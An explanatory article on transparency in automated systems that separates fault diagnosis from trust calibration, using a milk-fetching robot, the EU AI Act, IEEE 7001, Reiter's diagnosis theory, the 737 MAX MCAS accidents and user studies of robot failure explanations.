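# Transparency for Finding Faults and Transparency for Trust in Automated Systems

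## Faults, trust and what an automated system can disclose

Automation transparency means disclosing to a person what an automated system is doing, why, within what limits and with what likely result. The person is typically an *operator*, who supervises the system and can intervene in it, such as a pilot using autopilot, a technician in a power plant control room or a programmer monitoring a software agent. Operators use this information to work out what has gone wrong and to decide how much to rely on the system in future. A display that is good for one of these tasks may not be good for the other.

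A household robot illustrates the difference between transparency for finding faults and transparency for trust. Its owner, who is also its operator, sends it to the kitchen for the milk. It drives to the table and stops in front of the carton without picking it up. The owner wants to know what is wrong with the robot and whether she can trust it with her father's breakfast tomorrow while she is out.

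Suppose the robot's screen shows that its wrist camera is returning a black image. That largely explains the stop, and she can wipe the lens or look for a loose cable. But she can't tell whether the robot will work tomorrow, because a single splash of milk on the lens and failing wiring look the same on the screen. Now suppose the screen shows instead that the robot has fetched the milk on 58 of the last 60 mornings, and that both misses came before sunrise. She can then plan to have breakfast after eight with the lights on, but she still doesn't know which part failed. Two misses in the dark make the camera a more likely cause than the gripper, though this is only a hint.

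### What is wrong with the robot

A *fault* is the underlying defect or condition that makes a system behave wrongly, here perhaps the dead camera. A *failure* occurs when the fault keeps the system from doing what it should, in this case delivering the milk. A *symptom* is an observable sign of a possible fault, such as the motionless arm or an odd whirr from the wrist.

People confuse the words "fault", "symptom" and "failure" because one event can fall under two of them. When the robot stands still, that is a failure to the man waiting for breakfast and a symptom to whoever has to repair it. A fault or symptom can also occur without a failure. A smeared lens is a fault even when bright sun lets the robot find the milk carton, and a trembling grip is a symptom even if the milk arrives. One symptom can also come from many different faults. The arm would hang still if the shoulder motor had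 seized, if the software held a wrong weight for the carton, or if someone had put a cereal box in front of it. The cereal box is not a defect in the robot, so the definition of a fault has to include conditions as well as defects.

*Fault detection* is noticing that something is wrong, *fault diagnosis* is working out which fault is responsible, and *fault identification* covers both. The owner detects the problem within seconds because she is watching, while her father, in the next room, might take half an hour. Diagnosis takes either of them longer and requires information that distinguishes between the possible faults, such as whether the camera delivers a picture, whether the shoulder motor received a command, and which step of its plan the robot had reached. A "task failed" message only repeats what she can see. Researchers have since used failing robots to test what a more useful message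 has to contain.

### Whether to rely on it tomorrow

*Trust* is the attitude that a system will help one reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trusting a household robot to fetch milk for breakfast, for example, requires both that the robot could fail and that someone would mind a late breakfast. *Reliance* is the act of depending on the system, and it does not always accompany trust. An owner with a broken leg may rely on a robot she distrusts, while her neighbour trusts his robot but fetches the milk himself because he likes the walk. How often people use a system is therefore weak evidence of how much they trust it.

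*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches what the system can do. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, describe calibration as the user having a mental model of the system, relying on it within its capabilities and knowing its limits. As is common in this literature, their wording does not separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is an act. They illustrate poor calibration with a robot that supports elderly patients. Patients who fear the robot may refuse to use it and miss their treatment, while those who trust it too much may keep using it after it malfunctions because nothing has alerted them to the malfunction.

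An owner who knows that her robot succeeds on 58 mornings in 60 has well-calibrated trust over the two months, but she may not know on which mornings it will fail. For that she needs *discrimination*, the ability to accept a system's correct outputs and reject its wrong ones, case by case. Unlike the success rate alone, the note about sunrise gives her some of this ability.

In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, a report for Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) call it misleading to presume that transparency arose as an answer to the problem of trust. They point out that designers expect transparency to do more than adjust trust, and that trust has many bases unrelated to disclosed information. The owner may trust the robot because it has never dropped anything, or because her sister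 has one. Skraaning and colleagues also separate trust from finding faults when they set out what safe operation of a highly automated plant requires. Operators need *comprehensibility*, behaviour they can understand and predict, to rely on automation appropriately. Plant owners and regulators need *traceability*, the ability to find out how and why a failure happened so that it does not happen again.

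### Seeing into a system and seeing through it

The word "transparency" has a second meaning in engineering that is close to the reverse of the one used so far. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, want the operator to see *into* the automation, including its responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities, inner workings, performance and effects. In teleoperation, network design and mobile communications, as Skraaning and colleagues explain, people see *through* a transparent system, which is designed so well that it seems to vanish and they feel in direct contact with the task. Someone using a sensor glove to steer the milk robot's arm from another room would call the connection transparent if she forgot about it and felt she was picking up a carton herself.

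Two engineers could therefore agree that a system must be transparent and then build opposite things. Skraaning and colleagues recommend an older word, "apparency", for the seeing-into sense, but they use "seeing-into transparency" in most of their report. From here on, "transparency" without a qualifier means seeing into a system.

Seeing-through design, in which the operator relies on a function without thinking about it, is often the right choice. Electronic stability control in a car silently corrects a loss of traction during braking and steering, without the driver's involvement. Skraaning and colleagues credit it with saving thousands of lives a year and see little technical reason to show drivers its workings. But when a hidden function develops a fault, the operator has almost nothing to diagnose it with. This happened on the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots fought a flight-control system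 that their manuals did not mention. Skraaning and colleagues do not treat the accidents as refuting the approach. They note that full disclosure can overload operators, and that designers have no established guidance on when to disclose a function's workings and when to hide them.

They do offer a scale for how deeply operators of future plants might understand their automation:

- *Full comprehension*: the operator has a deep functional understanding of the inner workings. The milk robot's owner could follow the path from camera image to grasp plan to motor command.
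- *Attainable comprehension*: the system stays opaque, but the operator has the means to form a simplified rationale for its decisions and actions. The owner learns that the robot does not reach for things it cannot see clearly.
- *Minimal comprehension*: the automation is invisible to the operator, as in seeing-through design. Milk appears, and she gives the robot no thought.

Skraaning and colleagues drew the middle depth from research on explainable artificial intelligence, where developers either build models that people can interpret directly or add explanations afterwards to models that people cannot. They picture the result as a translucent box, between the glass box and the black one. They had found no design method made for it, so the category is an untested proposal. They intend the simplified rationale to justify what the automation does and to build trust in it. An explanation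 such as "It does not reach for what it cannot see clearly" might be enough for someone deciding whether to rely on the system at breakfast tomorrow, but it would not help anyone find a broken wire.

A system can be a black box by accident or by design, and the two look alike to an operator. Skraaning and colleagues observe that many learned models are incomprehensible because the technology is complex or immature, whereas the designer of a seeing-through system hides its workings on purpose and has, or should have, reason to think that nobody will need them.

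### Reliability, unexpected behaviour and decision making

People who want automated systems to be transparent disagree about what those systems should show. Theodorou and colleagues reviewed definitions of transparency in robotics and found work that stressed reliability, work that stressed unexpected behaviour, and work that tried to expose the system's decision making.

Reporting *reliability* means telling the user how prone the system is to error in a given context. In a 2003 experiment that Theodorou and colleagues recount, people who received extra feedback about an automated aid's failures knew it was imperfect and could adjust their trust, because they learned when they could rely on it. Other researchers recommend that the overseers of military robots have constant access to measures of reliability in the current situation, along with alerts about anything in the surroundings that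 affects it. For the milk robot, the record of 58 mornings in 60, with the remark about sunrise, helps the user decide whether to rely on it tomorrow.

Reporting *unexpected behaviour* means alerting the user when the robot detects that it is behaving abnormally. A robot may fail to recognise its own misbehaviour, and Theodorou and colleagues concede that such a monitor may amount to adding a second black box to fix the first. They reply that misbehaviour is often easier to recognise than to diagnose. A robot that keeps a model of its environment can detect that its sensor readings do not fit the model, and even estimate how unlikely they are, without any information about the cause. An alert would bring the owner to the kitchen sooner, but she would still have to diagnose the fault.

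Theodorou and colleagues prefer to define transparency as exposing a robot's *decision making*. They base this on the Principles of Robotics, published by a British research council, which state that a robot's machine nature should be transparent and that its design should not deceive vulnerable users. They argue that reports of reliability and unexpected events cover only exceptional circumstances, while a rule against deception always applies. They therefore want users to be able to request, at any time, an accurate and understandable account of the robot's capabilities, goals, progress towards those goals, sensory inputs, reliability and any unexpected events. A developer could then debug the robot much like ordinary software, by seeing which action it selects, why, and how it moves to the next.

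This definition includes the other two. On the morning of the missing milk, the owner could ask for both the camera's input and the robot's record, so one mechanism would help her with both jobs. But a designer who knows everything she may request still doesn't know what to show her when the robot stops, or which part of it she will read. Theodorou and colleagues acknowledge that their beliefs about the benefits still need to be tested.

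### Both jobs in law and in a technical standard

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text consolidated to 27 July 2026, addresses both fault-finding and trust. Under paragraph 4, a system that the Act classes as high-risk must be provided to the deployer, the organisation that uses it, in a way that enables the people overseeing it to meet several requirements, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" (point (a)). They must also be able to remain aware of a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias (point (b)). Further points cover interpreting the output correctly, deciding to disregard or reverse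 it, and stopping the system with a button or similar procedure.

Point (a) covers detecting and addressing anomalies but does not mention diagnosis, although it is hard to address a dysfunction well without some idea of its cause. Point (b) covers only one side of trust calibration, over-reliance, and leaves out cases like the patient who is too afraid of her care robot to use it. Awareness of a bias is also a weak remedy, because an overseer can know that people over-rely on machines and still be unable to tell whether the output in front of her is wrong.

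Legal scholars have raised related doubts. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds the awareness requirement hard to enforce. It also criticises the Act for focusing on providers, the companies that supply the systems, and neglecting design and context as causes of the bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, when overseers recognise automation bias, or when they understand a system's limitations well enough.

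The duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for what the European Parliament calls stand-alone high-risk systems, and until 2 August 2028 for AI that manufacturers embed as safety components in products under EU sectoral law. The regulation cites the late arrival of technical standards as one reason. Even after those dates, the owner of the milk robot may not be able to rely on Article 14, because the Act's high-risk duties work in conjunction with the product laws in Section A of its Annex I, and the Omnibus moved the law on machinery from that section to Section B.

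IEEE 7001, a technical standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is more specific about what to disclose and to whom. It sets separate levels of transparency for users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and expert witnesses, and the wider public. IEEE (2022) lists it as active, approved in December 2021 and published the following March. Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol who chaired the standard's working group, set out its premise in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017), writing that an elderly relative does not need the same understanding of her care robot as the engineer who repairs it. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, users need a simple way to understand what a system is doing and why, while investigators need to trace the internal process that may have led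 to a malfunction.

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which gives each group a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Each level is a property that an assessor can find present or absent. For robots, the abridged levels for users and investigators are as follows.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident, for playback |
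| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in an open or industry-standard format that also records high-level decisions |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if …?" | A log that also records the reasons for those decisions |
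| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

Certifiers start from documents that the manufacturer provides. At the lowest level of disclosure, these are a technical specification and evidence of how the manufacturer verified and validated the system. At higher levels, the manufacturer may also disclose the source code, everything needed to repeat the tests and, for systems that learn, the composition and origin of the training data.

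The investigators' column covers only what has already happened, and each level builds on the one below. The users' column covers both past and future behavior, and a designer may offer one level without the ones below it. A user might ask the robot why it just stopped at the table, or what it would do if the kitchen were dark. Winfield and colleagues value what-if questions like the second because the answers let a user build a mental model of how the robot will behave. The standard sorts information by who receives it, but the milk robot's owner belongs to two of these groups at once. When she wants to know which part has broken, she needs something closer to the investigator's log than to the user's manual.

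In a worked example from Winfield and colleagues, an imaginary company plans a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes, and chooses different levels of transparency for users and investigators. For users, it chooses levels 1 and 2 and leaves out the question-answering functions, because the robot has few behaviours and can signal them with lights and sounds. For investigators, it chooses level 3, a log that includes high-level decisions. The company has to justify both choices, which is probably the scheme's most useful requirement. The requirement for being labelled "compliant" is much weaker, since a system only has to reach level 1 for a single group.

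The levels establish that a system has a means of disclosure. Experiments are needed to determine whether it helps people diagnose faults faster or rely on the system more wisely. Winfield and colleagues cite a study in which explanation mechanisms made people over-confident in a model. They also report that the working group drafting the standard could not always foresee what a given group would want transparency for. Without a purpose, it was hard to determine what the standard should require or how to measure compliance.

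## How an operator gets from a symptom to a fault

An operator gets from a symptom to a working system in five steps. She notices unexpected behavior, locates it, distinguishes between its possible causes, chooses a remedy and checks whether the remedy worked. Each step requires different information from the system. She may repeat the steps, since a failed remedy is new evidence about the cause.

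### Noticing a departure

To notice a departure, someone has to have an expectation. The milk robot's owner expects the arm to move, so she sees at once that it has not. For quantities she cannot watch, the system has to supply the expectation. Engineers compute a *residual*, the observed value minus the predicted value:

r = y − ŷ

The residual is y − ŷ, where y is the sensor reading and ŷ is what a model of the healthy system predicts. Suppose a scale in the robot's wrist weighs whatever the robot lifts. If a full carton should weigh 1,060 grams and the scale shows 1,110, the residual is 50 grams.

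A healthy system's residual is rarely zero, because sensors are noisy and models are approximate. The system therefore raises an alarm only when the size of the residual exceeds a threshold. Suppose a healthy robot's residuals follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 20 grams, and a worn scale adds 50 grams to every reading.

| Threshold | False alarms with a healthy scale | Lifts on which a worn scale raises no alarm |
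|---|---|---|
| 40 grams | 4.6% of lifts (one in 22) | 31% |
| 60 grams | 0.27% of lifts (one in 370) | 69% |

Moving the threshold makes either false alarms or misses less common and the other more common, but better evidence reduces both. If the robot averages four lifts and their errors are independent, the scatter halves to 10 grams. A threshold of 30 grams then produces false alarms 0.27% of the time and misses the worn scale 2.3% of the time. Averaging causes a delay of four mornings.

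At this step the system should show the observed value, the predicted value and the threshold. From the alarm alone, the owner cannot tell a residual of 41 grams, which is probably noise, from one of 400 grams, which almost certainly is not.

False alarms also slow operators down after they have responded to them. *Fault management in supervisory control*, published in *Ergonomics*, reports two experiments on this. In the first, 39 students from maritime courses supervised simulated ship systems and diagnosed disturbances, some of which were false alarms. The false alarms changed how often the students sampled the subsystems and lengthened the time they took to solve problems. The participants were students, so the size of the effect on experienced crews is an open question.

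### Locating it

The robot works out the carton's position from a camera image, plans how to grasp it, turns the plan into motor commands and carries them out. The owner wants to find the first stage that received a correct input and produced a wrong output. If the position is right but no command has reached the motor, the fault is in the planning or in the connection between the planning and the motor.

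To do this, she needs each intermediate value and its time. If the stages form a single chain and only one has failed, she can check the middle, rule out half of the chain, and repeat, which takes four checks for 16 stages. Some displays also link each part to the function it serves, so she can start from the missing milk and work down to the parts involved.

Faults spread, which makes them harder to locate. A wrong carton position produces a wrong plan even when the planner is working correctly, and an operator who sees two alarms may look for two faults. The students in *Fault management in supervisory control* tended to deal with disturbances one after another. The researchers call this tunnel vision and give it as one reason the students handled spreading faults poorly. A list of alarms encourages this habit. An operator who can also see which subsystem feeds which can consider whether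 one disturbance caused the next.

### Separating the candidate causes

Suppose the robot has one sensor that measures the angle of its elbow, and it reads 40 degrees. The owner has no other reading to compare it with, so she can't tell whether it is right. If a second sensor reads 61 degrees, she knows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which. If a third reads 41 degrees, she can identify the second as faulty, provided that only one has failed. But if two sensors share a fault, for instance because the same workshop miscalibrated both, their wrong readings will match and she will reject the working sensor.

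A model's prediction can take the place of a missing sensor, as it does in a residual, but then the model may also be the source of the discrepancy. The extra 50 grams may mean that the scale is worn, or that the owner has started buying milk in a heavier carton and the model's prediction is out of date.

Most systems have parts that do different jobs, and there the operator cannot simply take a vote. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, worked out what she can conclude from a description of how healthy parts behave, without any record of past failures. His theory has three ingredients: a system description SD, written as sentences in logic, a finite list of components, and the observations OBS. The expression AB(c) means that component c is abnormal. Something is wrong when the observations contradict the assumption that every part is healthy, that is, when

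SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c) for every component c}

is inconsistent. A *conflict* is a set of components that cannot all be healthy, given what the operator has observed. A *diagnosis* is a minimal set of components such that, if those are abnormal and all the others healthy, the contradiction disappears. "Minimal" means that no component can be dropped from the set. It does not mean that no other diagnosis has fewer members.

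The milk robot has a lamp beside its camera (A), a cable that carries power to its wrist (B) and a gripper motor (C). The battery is healthy and the robot has switched on both the lamp and the motor, but the lamp is dark and the gripper isn't moving. If A and B were both healthy, the lamp would shine, so {A, B} is a conflict. If B and C were both healthy, the gripper would move, so {B, C} is another conflict.

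Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal *hitting sets* of the conflicts. A hitting set is a set that shares at least one member with every conflict. The cable belongs to both conflicts, so {B} is a diagnosis. If the cable is not at fault, the owner has to blame the lamp for the first conflict and the motor for the second, which gives {A, C}. The set {A, B} also hits both conflicts, but it is not minimal, because B is enough.

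To decide between {B} and {A, C}, she needs an observation that would differ between them, such as the voltage at the wrist end of the cable. If only the cable is faulty, the healthy lamp must be dark because it gets no power, so there should be no voltage. If the lamp and motor are faulty, the cable is healthy and the voltage should be normal. One reading rules out one of the two diagnoses. Checking the lamp again would not help, because both diagnoses explain why it is dark.

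The owner has some reason to suspect the cable before she measures anything. Reiter notes that people usually judge a single fault more likely than several at once, because they expect components to fail independently. If each part fails independently on one day in a thousand, the cable is about a thousand times as likely to fail on a given day as the lamp and motor are to fail together. This estimate would not hold if a power surge could burn out both the lamp and the motor.

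A measurement can also introduce new candidate diagnoses. Reiter discusses a device with three multipliers, each of which should output 6, and two adders. The first adder sums the outputs of the first and second multipliers, and the other sums those of the second and third. Both adders should output 12, but the first outputs 10. There are four diagnoses: the first multiplier alone, the first adder alone, and two pairs that include the second multiplier. The second multiplier should output 6 under the single-fault diagnoses and 4 under the pairs. If the technician measures 5, all four diagnoses are ruled out and four new ones replace them, each with three faulty parts. Reiter proves that dividing the candidates by measurement works reliably for single faults, but with multiple faults new candidates can appear.

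Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later found that Reiter's published search procedure can sometimes miss diagnoses, and they supplied a corrected version. The theory also requires a fixed list, made in advance, of the components that might fail. This limit matters more to an operator, who cannot use the theory to diagnose a fault in a part that isn't on the list.

### Choosing a remedy and checking it

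The operator needs to distinguish between causes only when their remedies differ. If the lamp, cable and motor are all in one replaceable wrist, the owner can swap the wrist without taking the voltage reading, but a repairer who wants to reuse the parts still needs the reading. At this step the system should show the available actions, the suspected faults each would address, and what the operator would lose by taking each one.

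A system can go further and recommend an action. The second experiment in *Fault management in supervisory control* compared two tools that do this, with 30 maritime students. With the interactive tool, students had to enter the symptom values before they received advice, while the automatic tool gave the correct action directly. Both tools gave the same advice, yet the students with the automatic tool took more incorrect actions. After the researchers removed the tools, the two groups performed equally well, although those who had used the interactive tool solved problems in a more structured way. Entering the values may have made the students look at the evidence, but the experiment does not rule out other explanations.

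To check a fix, the operator needs the same evidence that revealed the problem, preferably under the same conditions. The milk robot missed twice before sunrise, so a successful fetch at noon is weak evidence that the fix worked. A check can also reveal a second fault that the first one hid. The owner can't tell whether the lamp works while its cable is dead, so she may replace the cable and find that the lamp still doesn't light.

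### The 737 MAX: a component missing from the list

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's summary of its review, FAA (2020), they make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow in some rarely flown conditions, such as the approach to a stall. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software to correct this. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It did this in manual flight with the flaps up, when a sensor indicated a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, each with a vane that turns in the airflow, but MCAS relied on one at a time.

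On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. The two crashes killed 346 people in total, which matches the FAA's count. The figure of 364 in the Idaho report by Skraaning and colleagues is wrong, probably because someone transposed two digits.

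The Lion Air crew had many symptoms of a fault. Fortune's *Lion Air Pilots Battled Confusing Malfunctions Before Deadly Crash* (2018) describes warnings that began seconds after take-off and lasted until the crash, including the stick shaker, a loud device that warns of a stall. The angle-of-attack sensor was off by 21 degrees, according to AVweb's *Faulty Design, Weak Pilot Training and Maintenance Lapses Caused 737 MAX Crash*. MCAS acted on the false reading and pushed the nose down. Each time a pilot countered with the electric trim switch and then released it, MCAS reset and pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

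The pilots did not have an account of where the movement came from. Boeing had left MCAS out of the transition training as well as the manual, and Skraaning and colleagues write that the crew had no way to infer the system's intentions, activation or behaviour. In Reiter's terms, the pilots' list of components was incomplete. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, reached a similar conclusion in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). In a passage that The Independent quotes, the committee found that the missing information made it difficult for the crew to diagnose the problems and apply the corrective procedures.

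Several disclosures would have helped to separate the possible causes.

| Disclosure | What the Lion Air crew had | What it would have separated |
|---|---|---|
| An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors differ | The alert did not appear | A real approach to a stall from a false reading |
| A sign that MCAS is moving the stabiliser | None | A command from the flight computer from a fault in the trim motor or its wiring |
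| A description of MCAS and what triggers it | Absent from the manual and training | One sensor fault with many effects from several unrelated faults |
| A full record of the previous flight | Incomplete logs | A recurring fault from a new one |

The AOA DISAGREE alert in the first row should have been standard, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge. World of Aviation lists the missing alert among KNKT's contributing factors, because the crew could not record it and maintenance staff therefore could not use it to find the bad sensor. The alert alone probably would not have saved the flight, because a crew that had never heard of MCAS had little reason to connect a sensor near the nose with a movement at the tail.

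The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had met the same fault and landed safely. The Independent reported that a third pilot, travelling on the flight deck, helped them. The crew followed the checklist for a runaway stabiliser and used the cut-out switches. These stop the trim motor whatever is driving it, so the crew could disable MCAS without diagnosing the fault. But the fault stayed in the aircraft, and because the logs were incomplete, the next crew did not know that the stabiliser had run away the day before.

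The FAA concluded from that flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the failure could handle it using existing procedures. One success, with an extra pilot present, was weak evidence for this. In November 2018 the agency ordered airlines to use a revised runaway-stabiliser procedure, and the Ethiopian crash followed four months later. The FAA then found that neither crew could manage both the stabiliser and the many effects of a single sensor failure. It later reworded the checklist to cover movement that is continuous "or in a manner not appropriate for flight conditions". MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts, which a pilot looking for continuous movement might not recognise as a runaway.

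Maintenance staff introduced the Lion Air fault when they replaced an angle-of-attack sensor with one that an earlier repair had left mis-calibrated. KNKT could not establish that anyone had performed the installation test properly, but it verified that the existing test procedures would identify a mis-calibrated sensor. Checking the remedy, the last of the five steps, could therefore have caught the fault on the ground.

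### What the FAA required before the aircraft returned

On 18 November 2020 the FAA allowed the aircraft back into service, subject to changes in its design, procedures, maintenance and training. It relied on the final Indonesian report and on preliminary and interim reports from Ethiopia, where the investigation was still open. The main requirements were these:

- MCAS compares both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS and the related speed trim function switch off for the rest of the flight.
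- MCAS acts once for each high angle-of-attack event, and a limit on its total movement leaves the pilots able to hold the aircraft level with the control column alone.
- Each flight control computer checks the other's stabiliser commands and can shut down erroneous ones.
- AOA DISAGREE works on every aircraft. It appears when the readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds.
- Pilots receive eight new or revised procedures and special training.
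- Airlines test both sensors on each aircraft with a fixture that holds the vane at a known angle.
- Boeing and the airlines separate wiring to the stabiliser so that one wiring failure cannot create a hazard.

Most of the design changes mean that pilots don't have to diagnose a fault under pressure. The FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure should not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. This suits an aircraft with two sensors, because the software can detect that they disagree but cannot identify which one is wrong. When they disagree, it stops using both for MCAS, whichever one is wrong.

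The 5.5-degree figure is a threshold on a residual, with one sensor's reading serving as the prediction for the other's. Boeing based it on the sensors' mechanical and electrical tolerances and on brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. The FAA judged the threshold large enough to allow for those variations and small enough to keep erroneous data from activating MCAS.

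The pilots' AOA DISAGREE alert has a higher threshold than the MCAS cutoff. On the published figures, a steady difference of 7 degrees between the sensors would switch MCAS off and light a SPEED TRIM FAIL warning, but would not trigger AOA DISAGREE. The crew would know which function they had lost but not that the sensors disagreed. The FAA notes that the warning requires no crew action. The system also records an item for maintenance staff, who have to find the bad sensor.

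In normal operation, MCAS is still almost as hard to notice as before. The FAA's summary lists no changes to what the flight deck shows when MCAS activates as intended. Pilots now learn about MCAS in training, and the aircraft alerts them when MCAS fails.

### Faults that a system cannot report

Theodorou and colleagues cautioned that a robot may not detect its own misbehaviour, and the redesigned 737 MAX has the same limitation. The unit that processes the angle-of-attack signals labels each value as valid or not. It can detect a broken or short-circuited connection, which the FAA calls "detected failed", but not a vane bent by a bird or a miscalibrated sensor, because the circuit still works. It then passes on a wrong value labelled as valid, which the FAA calls "valid erroneous" data, and the Lion Air sensor failed in this way.

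A warning light driven by the same self-check would have stayed off during the Lion Air flight, because MCAS was responding as programmed to a false input that the check did not detect. Skraaning and colleagues report that Boeing once considered a light for MCAS failures and later merged it with the indicator for the speed trim system. That light would also have needed a way to recognise that the input was false.

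Comparing the two sensors provides that means, but the comparison stops when the unit detects a dead circuit on one side and MCAS continues with the other sensor alone. If the remaining sensor then gave a false reading, MCAS could act on it. The FAA accepted this because it considers a second independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because the new limits would confine MCAS to a single command of at most 2.5 degrees.

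The redesign also covers the case where a computer is too badly damaged to report its own failure. If one flight control computer detects erroneous stabiliser commands from the other, it blocks them and, once the aircraft is on the ground and moving slowly, turns on a STAB OUT OF TRIM light. Under the revised checklist, crews must not take off with that light on.

The comparison would also fail to detect an error shared by both sensors. If a workshop had mis-calibrated both vanes by 21 degrees in the same direction, their readings would agree and the unit would label both as valid. A mechanic with the test fixture could still find the error, because she would know the vane's true angle independently of the sensor readings.

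## What a failure explanation must contain

When a robot detects that it has failed, it can send its operator a message. The message can include the *action* that failed, the *context* that made it fail, such as an obstacle, and the *history* of what the robot had already accomplished. Researchers have tested which of these details people need by showing participants failing robots with different messages and scoring how well the participants identified the cause or fixed the problem.

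### Six causes in a simulated kitchen

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, compared all three kinds of content. They simulated a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, whose task was to carry an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter. There were five objects, one of them a milk carton, and six causes of failure, which made 30 failures in all. The causes form three pairs:

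| Failed action | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Moving the arm to the object | The object is too far away, or too close to other objects |
| Finding the object | The object is absent, or hidden from view |
| Navigating to the object | The robot is lost, or its motors are malfunctioning |

Each participant was in one of five groups. One group received no explanation, and the other four received messages that the researchers had written by hand. The table below shows the messages for a hidden object, slightly shortened. The last column gives the remaining uncertainty in *bits*. A question with two equally likely answers has one bit of uncertainty, and N equally likely causes have log₂ N bits.

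| Content | Message | Causes left | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6 | 2.58 |
| Action | The robot could not find the object | 2 | 1 |
| Action and context | The robot could not find the object because it is hidden from view | 1 | 0 |
| Action and history | The robot finished scanning but could not find the object | 2 | 1 |
| Action, context and history | The robot finished scanning but could not find the object because it is hidden from view | 1 | 0 |

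The failed action removes 1.58 bits, because it rules out four of the six causes, and the context removes the remaining bit. The history removes none here, because a robot that could not find the object must have looked for it, whether the object was hidden or absent. The history may still help a person follow what happened, since she does not have to work out how far the robot got.

In other cases the history might remove a full bit of uncertainty. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2020), *Explainable AI for System Failures*, is an earlier version of the study. In it, the lost robot finished its drive and then failed to pick out objects in its camera image, while the robot with bad motors failed during the drive. "Could not navigate to the object" fits both failures, but adding that the robot had finished moving would be true only for the lost robot.

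The calculation assumes that the causes are equally likely and that the operator knows all six. In a real kitchen, the milk might be absent nine times as often as it is hidden. "Could not find the object" would then leave only 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and an owner who went straight to the shop would usually be right. If the cause is not among those she knows, as with the Lion Air crew, the number of bits is not a useful measure. Das and colleagues left unknown errors to future work.

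### What the explanations improved

Participants first watched three successful runs. To set a baseline, they then diagnosed six failures, one for each cause, without any explanation. After that, they diagnosed twelve more with whatever messages their condition provided. For each failure they saw short animations of the robot's actions and three views of the final scene, so even the group without messages had some evidence. They named a cause and a remedy, then learned how accurate they had been. Das and colleagues recruited 80 people online and, because they wanted novices, dropped ten who made no mistakes at baseline. That left 70, with 13 to 15 in each condition.

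The researchers scored answers with F1, which combines two proportions. *Precision* (P) is how often a participant was right when she named a given cause, and *recall* (R) is how many of the failures with that cause she recognised:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Someone who answers "hidden" four times, when the object was hidden only twice, can have perfect recall but a precision of one half, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The outcome measure was improvement in F1 over baseline. In the results below, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the messages had no effect.

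| Comparison | Naming the cause | Naming the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with context against no explanation | p = 0.0012 | p = 0.007 |
| Messages with context against messages without it | p = 0.014 | No significant difference reported |
| Messages with history against no explanation | p = 0.003 | p = 0.006 |

Finding the remedy is a harder test than naming the cause, because a participant who has read that the object is hidden from view can name the cause by repeating this, but has to work out the remedy herself. Context had no clear overall effect on remedies in this study. In the 2020 version, which had 45 participants and no history condition, people chose the right remedy more often with context than with the failed action alone. Compared with no explanation, messages without context made participants more confident that they knew which action had failed, but did not make finding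 a remedy feel significantly easier.

Das and colleagues also separated *external* faults, which a person can see in the scene, from *internal* faults, which are not visible and often lie in hardware or software. For both kinds, participants named the cause better with the full message (action, context and history) than with no explanation (p = 0.027 for external faults, 0.0018 for internal ones). For external faults, they also did better with the full message than with the failed action alone (p = 0.017). On remedies, they did significantly better with the full message than with no explanation only for internal faults (p = 0.044). The researchers conclude that the full message is especially valuable for internal faults. That is plausible, since participants had no other evidence of the cause, but a smaller p-value doesn't show a larger benefit, and the researchers report no test of whether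 the benefit differed between the two kinds of fault.

### Whether history adds anything to context

Das and colleagues conclude that an explanation should contain both context and history, and the review *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) repeats that this combination is the most effective for non-experts. The experiment supports the weaker claim that people did better with the full message than with no message. The researchers report no comparison between the full message and the same message without its history, and with 13 to 15 people per condition, such a comparison could have detected only a large difference.

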